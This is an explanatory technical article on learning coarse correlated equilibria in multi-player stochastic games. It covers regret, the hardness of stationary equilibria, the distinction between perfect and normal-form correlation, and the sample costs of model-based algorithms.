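# Learning coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum stochastic games: what the polynomial-sample guarantees cover and what they cost

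## Stochastic games, regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

A stochastic game models several players who act over a number of steps in a shared environment. At each step, their combined choices determine what each player earns and what situation they all face next. For example, two shops that set prices every week are playing a stochastic game if this week's prices affect how many customers come next week. In the learning version, the players know neither the rewards nor how the situation changes. They can only play the game repeatedly and use the results to build a joint plan that no player would gain by abandoning.

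Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and much of the machine learning literature calls it a Markov game.

### The game and its values

The game has m players, S states and H steps per episode, all finite. Player i has A_i actions, and A is the largest A_i. Every episode begins in the same state s_1. At step h, all players see the current state s_h and simultaneously choose actions, which form the joint action a_h. Player i then receives a reward r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h) between 0 and 1, and the next state is drawn from the distribution P_h(· | s_h, a_h). "General-sum" means that the players' rewards need not be related, so their interests may align, conflict or do some of each. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning, when there is one player, and to a one-shot game, described by a payoff table, when there is one state and H = 1.

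A policy for player i is a rule for picking its actions, possibly with some randomness and possibly using everything that has happened so far in the episode. A joint policy π covers all the players at once, and it may link their choices through a random number that all of them receive at the start of the episode. Player i's value under π is its expected total reward:

V_i(π) = E[ r_{i,1}(s_1, a_1) + … + r_{i,H}(s_H, a_H) ]

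This lies between 0 and H, so an error of 1 is large in a two-step game and small in a thousand-step one. Papers use different scales. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, scale the rewards so that an episode's total stays between −1 and 1. An error of ε on their scale equals εH/2 on this one.

Now suppose player i drops out of the plan and follows some policy π_i′ of its own while the others carry on. Write π_{−i} for the others' part of the plan. The best that player i can do is

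V_i(†, π_{−i}) = max over π_i′ of V_i(π_i′ × π_{−i}).

The × sign means that the deviator chooses independently of the shared random number, while the others still use it to coordinate. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe in *V-Learning* that some deterministic policy always attains this maximum, though it may have to depend on the history of the episode.

A joint policy π is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if

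V_i(†, π_{−i}) − V_i(π) ≤ ε for every player i.

The largest of the m differences is the CCE gap of π, and a policy with no gap is an exact CCE. The equilibrium is called "coarse" because a player must decide whether to leave the plan before learning what it tells the player to do. Correlated equilibrium is stricter because it lets the player hear each instruction before choosing whether to obey.

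### Hawk-Dove

Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, illustrate the definition with Hawk-Dove, a one-shot game about two animals that want the same resource. The first action is to give way and the second is to fight. Each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's. (Dividing everything by 5 would bring the payoffs into [0,1] and change nothing else.)

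| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **a2** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

One joint policy puts probability 1/3 on each of (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b1), so the animals never both fight. A player who obeys it earns (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3 on average. If the row player ignores the plan, the column player still plays b1 two-thirds of the time. Always playing a1 then earns 4 · 2/3 + 1 · 1/3 = 3, and always fighting (a2) earns 5 · 2/3 + 0 · 1/3 = 10/3. Neither beats obeying, though always fighting ties with it. By symmetry the same is true for the column player, so the policy is a CCE.

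The plan needs the correlation to be an equilibrium. Suppose each player still gives way two-thirds of the time but rolls their own dice. Both then fight in one round out of nine, and each earns 28/9. Always fighting still earns 10/3, which is 2/9 more, so the plan is no longer an equilibrium.

### Why the target is not a Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy with no gap in which the players randomise independently, so every Nash equilibrium is a CCE. Hawk-Dove has three Nash equilibria: (a1, b2), (a2, b1), and the one in which both players flip a fair coin and earn 2.5 each. No one knows how to find a Nash equilibrium efficiently. Otherwise it would be the natural thing to learn, since it is older and better known than CCE and needs no shared random number.

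The obstacle is that computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-hard. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes PPAD as a class of problems whose solutions must exist because of one particular combinatorial principle. The principle concerns an enormous graph in which every node has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow, and a short program computes the neighbours of any node. If a node has an outgoing arrow but no incoming one, the path that starts there must end at some other node. Following the path to its end may take exponentially many steps, and no general shortcut is known. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as finding such an end. The more familiar label "NP-complete" does not fit, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions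 and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is already hard in one-shot games. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for four players, others soon extended the result to three, and Chen and Deng extended it to two. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the two-player problem remains PPAD-complete even when the permitted error shrinks only as one over a polynomial in the number of actions.

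Polynomial-time algorithms can find approximate Nash equilibria when the allowed error is large enough, but the error they guarantee grows with the number of players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with payoffs in [0,1], the best known guarantee for two players is an error of about 0.31. As the number of players grows, the known guarantees approach 1, an error that any behaviour achieves. The paper also proves that no fixed error below 1 can be guaranteed in polynomial time for every number of players, provided that the path-following problem above takes close to exponential time.

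That proviso is a conjecture, and so is the weaker claim that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Support for the weaker claim comes largely from cryptography. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, list results that derive the hardness of PPAD from assumptions such as the difficulty of certain lattice problems. The exponential time hypothesis, a related conjecture about logical formulas, was refuted in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported, but Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms do not directly contradict the PPAD version of the hypothesis.

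A CCE of a one-shot game is far easier to find, because it solves a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities x(a) of the joint actions. They must be non-negative, add up to one and satisfy, for every player i and every fixed action a_i′,

Σ_a x(a) · [ u_i(a_i′, a_{−i}) − u_i(a) ] ≤ 0,

where u_i is player i's payoff. Every condition is linear in x. A Nash equilibrium has to meet the further condition that x is a product of separate distributions, one per player, and that condition is not linear.

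For Hawk-Dove, the inequalities require that neither (a1, b1) nor (a2, b2) be more likely than (a1, b2) or than (a2, b1). Among the policies that satisfy them, the one that puts probability 1/3 on each of three joint actions has the highest combined payoff, 20/3, compared with 6 at either pure Nash equilibrium and 5 at the mixed one. The linear program has one unknown for every joint action, so solving it is easy only relative to the size of the payoff table.

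### Regret, and why it produces a CCE in one-shot games

Solving a linear program for a CCE requires the payoff table, which learners do not have. CCE is an attractive learning target because players can reach one without seeing the table or one another's payoffs, as long as each player keeps its regret low.

Let the players repeat a one-shot game for T rounds. In round t they randomise independently, and x^t is the resulting distribution over joint actions. Player i's regret is how much more its best fixed action would have earned against the same opponents' play:

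Reg_i(T) = max over a′ of Σ_t u_i(a′, x^t_{−i}) − Σ_t u_i(x^t)

Under the average play x̄, one of the T rounds is drawn uniformly at random and every player plays as they did in that round. Player i's expected payoff is then (1/T) Σ_t u_i(x^t). If player i switches to a fixed action a′ while the others still play as in the drawn round, the expected payoff becomes (1/T) Σ_t u_i(a′, x^t_{−i}). The gain from switching is at most Reg_i(T)/T. A randomised deviation is a mixture of fixed actions, so it does no better than the best of them. Therefore x̄ is an ε-approximate CCE, where ε is the largest of the players' regrets divided by T.

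The proof does not depend on why the opponents behaved as they did, so each player can run any low-regret method. Even for players who see only the payoff of the action they took, there are methods whose regret grows roughly as √(TA), as Foster and colleagues note, with no dependence on the number of players. Reaching an ε-approximate CCE therefore takes on the order of A/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

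Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, get a faster rate, with an error that falls almost as 1/T, including in multi-step games. But their learners receive exact expected payoffs and transition probabilities from an oracle. T counts updates, so the rate gives little indication of how many episodes learners would have to play.

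The average has to be taken over the players' joint play. For example, two Hawk-Dove learners who cycle through (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b1) for 300 rounds earn 1,000 each. Either would have earned 1,000 by always fighting and 900 by always giving way, so neither has any regret, and the average of their joint play is the CCE from before. Averaging each player's actions separately gives the version with independent dice, where a player gains 2/9 by fighting. To play x̄ afterwards, both players need to know which round was drawn, so they need a shared random number, or shared seed.

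### What changes when actions move the state

Replacing "action" with "policy" throughout extends the argument to stochastic games. Foster and colleagues state it as an equivalence: every player's regret over T episodes is at most εT exactly when the uniform average of the T joint policies is an ε-approximate CCE. But the argument no longer comes with an efficient way to keep regret low. A player with two actions, ten states and ten steps already has 2^100 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and step, and many more that use the history, so treating each policy as one action of a one-shot game is infeasible.

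A single learner in a fixed environment can get around this by combining data from different episodes. What it saw at step 2 of episode 5 and at step 3 of episode 90 concerns the same environment, so it can estimate the value of a policy that it has never run from start to finish. This doesn't work when other learners are present, because the data from episode 5 depends on how they behaved then, and their behavior has changed by episode 90.

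Player i also doesn't know what its opponents would have done in the states it didn't visit during an episode. This matters because regret compares what player i earned with what another policy would have earned in the same episodes, and that policy would have visited other states. In a stochastic game, a different choice changes which payoff table comes next as well as the current payoff, which is all it changes in a one-shot game.

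Averaging over episodes adds a separate complication, which a small game from Foster and colleagues illustrates. The game has one state, two steps and two actions per player. Player 1 earns 1/2 at the first step if player 2 plays action 1, and 1/2 at the second step if the two actions match. Player 2 flips a coin at the start to choose an action and plays it at both steps. If player 1 ignores the past, it earns 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 on average, whatever it does. If it uses its first reward to infer player 2's action, it can always match at the second step and earn 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 on average. An average over past episodes has the same structure, with the randomly drawn episode in place of the coin flip. A deviator can watch the early steps, guess which episode the others are replaying, and exploit the guess.

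Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, constructed a game in which the number of states and actions is proportional to H. In each episode, the opponent picks at random from a set of H policies that are unknown to the learner and depend only on the current state and step. Even though the learner sees the opponent's actions and competes only against the best fixed policy of the same kind, its regret over K episodes is at least of order min(K, 2^H)/H. The regret per episode therefore does not begin to vanish until K is around 2^H, which is about a trillion episodes for H = 40.

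The opponent in that construction is not a fellow learner. Foster and colleagues showed that the difficulty remains in general even when all players run the same well-chosen algorithm, assuming that PPAD-hard problems are as hard as believed. The algorithms that do find a CCE, such as V-learning, require low regret only at each state and step separately, and assemble the joint policy from the training record after play ends.

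### What the learners see, and what "polynomial" means

The players play K episodes. In each episode, a player observes the states and its own actions and rewards, but not the others' actions, rewards or policies. The players do not communicate while they learn. Mao and Başar also allow each player to be unaware that the others exist. No player has a simulator that can be set to an arbitrary state, so a player can learn about a state only by reaching it during play, which depends partly on the other players' actions.

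The standard guarantee in this setting is that, after enough episodes, the output policy is an ε-approximate CCE with probability at least 1 − p. The sample-complexity theorem in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) is a recent example. The number of episodes is polynomial in H, S, A and 1/ε if it is at most a constant times fixed powers of these four quantities, usually with additional logarithmic factors.

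Jin and colleagues show that V-learning needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes. Doubling the number of states S doubles this bound, halving the error ε quadruples it, and doubling the horizon H multiplies it by 32. The bound does not grow exponentially with the number of players because A is the number of actions available to a single player, whereas a table of the whole game would have A_1 × … × A_m entries for every state and step.

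A polynomial bound can still be large. With ten steps, ten states, ten actions and an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the formula gives ten million episodes, before including constants and logarithmic factors.

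## Deciding which kind of equilibrium to aim for

The definition of an ε-approximate CCE leaves three things open. The joint policy may use the whole history of the episode or only part of it. The no-gain condition may apply only at the start of an episode or at every state of the game. A player may have to decide whether to leave the plan before hearing any instructions, or may hear them first. These choices affect how much protection the equilibrium offers, and some of them make a problem PPAD-hard that could otherwise be solved in polynomial time.

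### What the policy may look at

The broadest class of policies can depend on everything that has happened in the episode and on a seed shared from the start. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, so it consists of one distribution over joint actions for each of the HS state-step pairs. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it needs only S distributions.

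In a game with a fixed last step, players usually want to behave differently near the end, so a stationary policy makes little sense. Researchers instead study stationary policies in games that never end, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward at step h counts γ^(h−1) times as much as a reward at step 1, and multiplying the total by 1 − γ rescales it to the size of a single reward. Fink and Takahashi proved that every such game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, as *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) recounts. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so a stationary CCE always exists, but finding one is difficult.

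Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, compared the three classes:

| Policy class | Computing a CCE of a known game | Learning a CCE from episodes |
|---|---|---|
| May use the history or a shared seed | Polynomial | Polynomial, for example with V-learning |
| Markov, may use the step number | Polynomial, by backward induction | Polynomial since 2022; earlier methods were exponential in the number of players |
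| Stationary | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

Backward induction starts at the last step, where each state is a one-shot game and a linear program finds a CCE of it. The players' payoffs in that CCE become the values of reaching the state. Adding these values to the rewards one step earlier turns each state there into a one-shot game as well, and the procedure repeats back to step 1. No player gains by deviating from the resulting joint policy. Whatever a deviator does now, it can expect at most the computed values afterwards, and the payoffs used to find the current state's CCE already include those values.

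*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that players need shared randomness to carry out a Markov CCE, just as they do for a history-dependent one. The Markov version uses a fresh random draw at each step, whereas a shared seed that lasts the whole episode can also link what the players do at different steps.

If the other players follow a Markov policy, a deviator faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which some deterministic Markov policy does at least as well as any policy that uses the history. A guarantee then only needs to rule out gains from Markov deviations. If the others follow a plan picked by a seed, a deviator can gain by remembering the early steps, as in the coin-flip game of Foster and colleagues, so a guarantee for a seed-dependent policy has to cover deviations that use the history.

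### From the starting state or from every state

Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a shop opposite an established one. If the newcomer stays away, it earns 0.4 and the established shop earns 1. If the newcomer opens, the established shop can share the market, in which case the newcomer earns 0.8 and the established shop earns 0.5, or start a price war, in which case both earn 0.

In one plan, the newcomer stays away and the established shop would respond to an opening with a price war. This plan is an exact CCE because neither gains by leaving it at the start. Opening would cut the newcomer's payoff from 0.4 to 0, and the established shop is already getting its best outcome. But the plan relies on a threat the established shop would rather not carry out, since if the newcomer did open, the shop would gain 0.5 by abandoning the price war.

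A *perfect* CCE excludes such plans by requiring that no player can gain more than ε by deviating from any state onward. Backward induction produces one because it solves the game at every state, including those the players never reach.

Learners who see only episodes can't do the same. Suppose one state comes up in one episode out of a billion, whatever the players do. In one version of the game, the first of a player's two actions earns 1 there and the second earns 0. In another version, the payoffs are reversed. After a million episodes, the players have almost certainly never seen the state, so they can't tell the versions apart. If the learned policy plays the first action with probability q, it falls short of the best payoff in that state by 1 − q in one version and by q in the other, so by at least 1/2 in one of them. Measured from the start of the episode, the same mistake lowers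 the player's expected payoff by at most a billionth. If the state is unreachable, the players can't tell the versions apart after any number of episodes.

For this reason, when the players have to learn, Daskalakis and colleagues guarantee an equilibrium only from the start of the game. The V-learning guarantee has the same limit. Both allow plans like the shop's threat. To check behaviour in states that play hardly ever reaches, the players would need a simulator they could set to any state.

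### Why a single rule per state is hard to find

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and turn-based play. In a turn-based game, only one player's action has any effect at each state, so correlating the players' actions gains nothing and a CCE is effectively a Nash equilibrium. It is therefore enough to show that stationary Nash equilibria are hard to find. Learning a stationary CCE can't be easier than computing one, because anyone with a full description of the game can simulate the episodes and run the learning algorithm on them.

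The proof turns circuits into games. Every node of the circuit has a value between 0 and 1, and gates restrict these values. One type of gate makes a node equal to a weighted sum of two others, cut off at 0 and 1, and another type compares two nodes. The wires may form loops, so the values can't always be calculated one after another, and a solution has to satisfy all the gates at once. Rubinstein had proved that finding such values is PPAD-complete even if each gate tolerates a small fixed error.

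In the game, each node becomes a state whose owner chooses between action 0 and action 1, and the node's value is the probability of action 1. A few extra states and suitable rewards then imitate each gate. The simplest case is a gate that copies the value of node u to node v:

- The gate has a helper state w, which belongs to the other player. From w, that player can move to u or to v, and it earns a reward if the node it reaches plays action 1. It therefore moves to whichever node has the higher value.
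- The owner of v can stop and earn nothing (action 1) or move to w (action 0). Moving to w earns it a reward if the owner of w picks v and costs it the same amount if the owner of w picks u.

In equilibrium, v and u must have the same value, up to a small error. If v had a higher value than u, the owner of w would pick v. The owner of v would then always move to w and never play action 1, so v would have the value 0 and could not be higher. If v had a lower value than u, the owner of w would pick u and the owner of v would always stop, so v would have the value 1 and could not be lower. Discounting limits how much rewards elsewhere in the game can disturb these choices.

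The gadgets fit together easily if every state has a different owner. With two players, one owns all the nodes and the other owns all the helper states, so two gates may require different rewards for the same player at the same state. Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit to prevent these conflicts. Hansen and Nie later found a simpler proof for stationary Nash equilibria, and they credit Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford with a separate hardness result.

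The required accuracy depends on where the equilibrium condition applies. If it applies at every state, a small fixed ε makes every gadget work. If the gap is instead averaged over the possible starting states, a few gadgets can fail badly without adding much to it. An error of order 1/S is then small enough to prevent any failures, but a fixed ε is not.

To prove hardness for a fixed error from the start, Daskalakis and colleagues assumed the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which is that satisfying all but a small fixed fraction of a circuit's gates is PPAD-hard. Later work often uses a simpler circuit with values 0, 1 and "undetermined", and *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two versions of the conjecture are equivalent. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has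 since announced a proof of the original conjecture. The original is slightly stronger than the version these hardness results need, so with that proof they hold for a fixed error without any extra conjecture.

### Hardness without turn-taking

CCE and Nash equilibrium are the same in turn-based games, so hardness results for those games can't establish whether CCE is hard in its own right. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* by showing that finding a stationary CCE is still PPAD-hard in games where one player, the controller, determines all the transitions while both players affect the rewards. This holds even with two players and two actions each.

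In the construction, the second player earns 1 when its action matches the controller's, and the controller earns 1 when the second player chooses action 1. The discount factor is 1/16, so immediate rewards outweigh later ones. The probability that the second player chooses action 1 at a state represents the value of a circuit node. A probability of at most 1/4 counts as 0, and a probability of at least 3/4 counts as 1.

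For a NOT gate, the controller's action 0 at the output state leads to the input state, and action 1 leads to a dead end worth exactly 1/2 to the controller. If the input is 0, the input state is worth at most 19/64 to the controller, so it prefers the dead end and plays action 1. If the input is 1, the input state is worth at least 45/64, so the controller plays action 0. The second player wants to match the controller, so it copies this choice and the output takes the correct value.

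The players' actions can stay correlated throughout. Farina and colleagues give an example with an exact CCE in which, at one state, both players choose action 0 four times out of five and both choose action 1 otherwise. If they randomized independently with the same frequencies, they would match only 68% of the time, and the second player could raise this to 80% by always choosing action 0. The correlated plan still encodes a solution of the circuit, even though playing the same frequencies independently would not be a Nash equilibrium.

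Correlation complicates the proof for equilibrium from the start. When the second player switches to a better match at some states, it may lose the benefit of correlation at others, and the two effects can cancel in the average. Farina and colleagues therefore pay the controller a small bonus for mismatching, which exposes the failures that correlation would otherwise hide. Without the conjecture, the bonus has to shrink as the number of states grows, and the hardness result then covers only errors of order 1/S². In the table, c and κ are fixed positive constants:

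| Result | At every state | From the start, without the conjecture | From the start, with PCP for PPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues: turn-based | Hard for a fixed ε | Hard for ε = c/S | Hard for a fixed ε |
| Farina and colleagues: one controller | Hard for any ε below 1/65,536 | Hard for ε below κ/S² | Hard for a fixed ε |

An error of 1/65,536 is small, but non-stationary policies reach it easily in the same games. With a discount factor of 1/16, everything after the fifth step carries less than a millionth of the total weight, so backward induction over five steps, followed by arbitrary play, gives an equilibrium with an error below one in a million. This takes five rules per state. A stationary policy needs only one, which saves a little memory, but finding one that is accurate to 1/65,536 is PPAD-hard.

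Single-controller games also have an efficient alternative that uses a seed. The players can run low-regret methods over stationary policies, because only the controller's policy affects how often each state comes up. They then use the seed to draw one of the resulting policy combinations and follow it for the whole game. Each combination is stationary, but the mixture isn't Markov, since the seed links the players' behaviour at different states. Farina and colleagues establish this equilibrium only against deviations to stationary policies, so a player who used the early steps to guess the seed might still gain by deviating.

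Finding a stationary CCE can still be hard in zero-sum games with more than two players. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) studies games in which each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player interactions with its neighbours in a network. It proves that finding a stationary CCE in these games is PPAD-hard unless the network is a star, with one player at the centre and all the others connected only to it.

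### Bad advice in a CCE

A CCE in any of these policy classes can tell players to do something foolish. Take a symmetric one-shot game with three actions, where the cells show the row player's payoffs and the column player's payoffs are the mirror image:

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **D** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The joint policy puts probability 1/3 on each of (A, A), (B, B) and (D, D), so a player who follows it earns (3 + 3 + 1)/3 = 7/3 on average. A player who instead commits beforehand to a fixed action faces an opponent who plays each action a third of the time. That player earns an average of (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2 by always playing A, and 1 by always playing B or D. Committing to a fixed action therefore lowers the average payoff by at least 1/3, so the policy is a CCE.

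A earns exactly 1 more than D whatever the opponent does, yet the plan calls for D a third of the time. The plan is still a coarse correlated equilibrium because a player who deviates must give up all the instructions at once, and coordinating on A and B is worth more than avoiding D. Players who cycled through the three cells forever would have no external regret, although each could do better by replacing every D with an A.

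The definition also places no condition on total payoff. This game has Nash equilibria at (A, A) and (B, B), which give each player 3. In a third equilibrium, each player independently plays A two-fifths of the time and B three-fifths of the time, and averages 1.8. All three are CCEs, and so is the plan that includes D. A theorem that guarantees an approximate CCE doesn't determine which of these the players will reach.

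### Equilibria that hold after the players hear their instructions

A correlated equilibrium rules out the advice to play D. In a one-shot game, a distribution over joint actions a is a δ-approximate correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every function φ from player i's actions to its actions,

E[ u_i(φ(a_i), a_{−i}) − u_i(a) ] ≤ δ.

The function φ describes how the player responds to each instruction. In the example, the function that replaces D with A and keeps the other instructions gains 1 with probability 1/3, so the plan isn't a correlated equilibrium for any δ below 1/3. The CCE condition applies only to functions that replace every instruction with the same action. Players can learn a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game by keeping their swap regret low, a stricter standard than ordinary regret.

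In a stochastic game, the timing of the players' instructions also matters. Players may receive one action at a time, as they reach each state, or their entire policy before the episode starts. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deviating even after seeing its entire policy. The name comes from treating the stochastic game as an enormous one-shot game, in "normal form", where each action is a complete policy.

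*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a two-step game. Player 1 can take a payoff of 5/4 and end the game, or continue to "Bach or Stravinsky", where the two players earn (2, 1) if both choose Bach, (1, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing if their choices differ. If a fair coin decides which option both players choose, player 1 earns 3/2 on average. This is more than 5/4, so player 1 continues under backward induction.

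If player 1 learns the concert only after continuing, it has no reason to disobey. Choosing the other concert would earn nothing, and taking the 5/4 at the start would earn less than 3/2. Now suppose it sees its whole policy in advance. If the policy is to choose Bach, it continues and earns 2. If the policy is to choose Stravinsky, continuing would earn only 1, so it takes the 5/4. Its average rises to (2 + 5/4)/2 = 13/8, a gain of 1/8. The plan is therefore a CCE but not a normal-form correlated equilibrium.

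In some real systems, players see their instructions in advance. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of a traffic coordinator that sends complete routing policies to autonomous vehicles before they set off. A shared seed can have the same effect if a player can use it at the start of the episode to work out its later instructions.

The proposed remedy is to choose, at each state during backward induction, a correlated equilibrium in which a player who obeys has the same expected payoff whatever the instruction. A player then learns nothing from a later instruction about how well it will do at that state. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players always choosing Bach qualifies, and player 1 continues. The mixed Nash equilibrium also qualifies, but it gives player 1 only 2/3, so player 1 takes the 5/4 instead.

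To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm tries a grid of possible payoffs for each player and solves a linear program for each combination. It then draws the instructions independently at different states. For n players, the running time is S(AH/ε)^O(n) times a polynomial in the number of bits needed to describe the game, where S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. The time is polynomial when the number of players is fixed, but it grows exponentially with that number. The algorithm also needs a full description of the game and runs centrally, so separate players can't use it to learn from episodes.

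This drawback is hard to avoid if the instructions at different states are independent. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium of that kind is PPAD-hard even in two-step games. They prove this for games with n + 1 players, two actions per player and an error of order 1/n, where the input describes the payoffs compactly instead of listing them for every joint action. They also prove it for three players and a fixed number of states, but only for exponentially small errors. Whether linking the instructions across states would allow an efficient algorithm for many players remains open.

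## Estimating the whole game: the cost of joint actions

Backward induction finds a Markov CCE when the rewards and transition probabilities are known. When they are unknown, the most direct approach is to estimate them from play and run backward induction on the estimates. Liu, Yu and colleagues turned this idea into the first algorithm with a proven bound on the number of episodes it needs in general-sum stochastic games with any number of players, in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020). The bound is polynomial in the size of the game's table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

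The method is centralised. A controller sees every player's actions and rewards, computes a joint policy and tells each player what to do at each step.

### One round of the algorithm

For every step h, state s and joint action a, the controller counts how often the players have taken a in s and which states came next. It uses the observed frequencies as its estimates P̂_h(· | s, a) of the transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues treat each reward as a fixed number, so a single visit reveals it, and they note that random rewards would be no harder to learn than the transitions.

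The controller also keeps a high estimate Q⁺ and a low estimate Q⁻ of what each player earns from step h onward if the joint action at s is a. These start at H and 0. Before each episode, the controller works backwards from step H to step 1:

1. For every state and every joint action that the players have taken t ≥ 1 times, it recomputes both estimates for each player i:

   Q⁺_{i,h}(s, a) = min{ r_{i,h}(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) V⁺_{i,h+1}(s′) + β_t, H }

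   Q⁻_{i,h}(s, a) = max{ r_{i,h}(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) V⁻_{i,h+1}(s′) − β_t, 0 }

2. At every state, it finds a CCE π_h(· | s) of the one-shot game in which the payoffs are the high estimates Q⁺.
3. It averages Q⁺ and Q⁻ over π_h(· | s), which gives the state's values V⁺_{i,h}(s) and V⁻_{i,h}(s) for use one step earlier.

The values after step H are zero. The players then follow π for one episode, and the controller updates its counts. For each policy, the controller computes the difference between V⁺ and V⁻ at the starting state for every player and takes the largest. When training ends, it outputs the policy for which this largest difference is smallest.

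The term β_t is an exploration bonus of order √(SH²/t), up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it equals √(2000/t) for a game with five states and twenty steps. The bonus therefore keeps Q⁺ at its cap of 20 for the first five visits and takes 2,000 visits to fall to 1.

### The linear program at each state

Step 2 uses the same linear program as for a one-shot CCE with known payoffs, but with the optimistic values Q⁺_{i,h}(s, a) in place of the payoffs u_i(a). The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and the constraints ensure that no player can gain by switching to a fixed action. The program needs no objective because any distribution that meets the constraints is acceptable.

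Each program has A_1 × … × A_m unknowns but only A_1 + … + A_m constraints on deviations. With two players and three actions each, that is 9 unknowns and 6 constraints. If the game has five states and twenty steps, the controller solves 100 of these small programs per episode. With ten players and ten actions each, a single program has ten billion unknowns and 100 constraints.

### Why the bonuses lead to an equilibrium

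With high probability, V⁺ is at least what a player could earn by deviating from π, and V⁻ is at most what the player earns by following π. So the CCE gap of π is no larger than the largest difference between V⁺ and V⁻ across players at the starting state. The controller can compute this difference without knowing the true game, so it can also stop as soon as the difference falls below ε.

The proof that V⁺ is at least the value of the best deviation works backwards from the last step. Suppose the claim holds at step h + 1. The bonus covers the error in the estimated transitions, so Q⁺ at step h is at least what the player would earn if the current joint action were a and the player deviated optimally afterwards. V⁺ at step h is the average of Q⁺ under the plan. By the constraints of the linear program, this is at least the average when the player switches to any fixed action, so the claim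 holds at step h too. The argument for V⁻ doesn't need an equilibrium, because V⁻ only estimates the value of obeying the plan.

The factor √S in the bonus comes from using the same data twice. Averaging a fixed function of the next state, with values up to H, over t samples would give an error of about H/√t. But the controller averages a deviator's value against π, and it computed π from those same samples. The bound therefore has to hold for all possible value functions at once, which multiplies the bonus by √S and the number of episodes by S. Liu and colleagues remove this extra S in two-player zero-sum games by adding a second kind of bonus, but the technique doesn't extend to general-sum games.

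Bonuses like these are hard to calculate when the model is more complicated than a table. *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a deliberately biased model. Its algorithm computes an equilibrium of the current model, then refits the model to the data while favouring versions in which players could gain a lot by deviating from that equilibrium. The players try the equilibrium once and each player's best deviation once, so they collect data where a deviation might increase a player's reward.

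For m players and a linear model with d parameters, Yang and colleagues' method requires on the order of m·d²H³/ε² episodes. The number of joint actions doesn't appear in this formula, but d grows with it if every joint action needs its own parameters. The guarantee is also weaker than the usual one, because it limits the players' average gain from deviating, not the largest gain.

### Where the product comes from

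Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an ε-approximate CCE, with high probability, after a number of episodes of order

H⁴S² · (A_1 × … × A_m) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The product enters when the bonuses are added up. Apart from constants and random fluctuations, the gap of the policy in any episode is at most the sum of the bonuses for the joint actions that the players take.

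Consider one step h over K episodes. A state and joint action that come up n times contribute 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n, times the bonus scale H√S. The K visits are divided among S · ∏A_i combinations, where ∏A_i stands for the product A_1 × … × A_m. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and it is then about H√S · √(K · S · ∏A_i). Adding up the H steps and dividing by K gives an average gap of

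H²S · √(∏A_i / K),

which falls to ε when K reaches the bound above. The output policy has the smallest certified gap, so it does at least as well as this average guarantee.

The linear program may return one untried joint action after another until none are left. An untried joint action has the estimate H for every player, which is the highest possible estimate, so playing it with certainty is an exact CCE of the estimated one-shot game, whatever the other estimates are.

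Jin and colleagues give ten players with ten actions each as an example of a fairly small application that is already impractical. Each state has 10^10 joint actions. Trying each once, at one state and one step, would take nearly four months at a thousand episodes per second.

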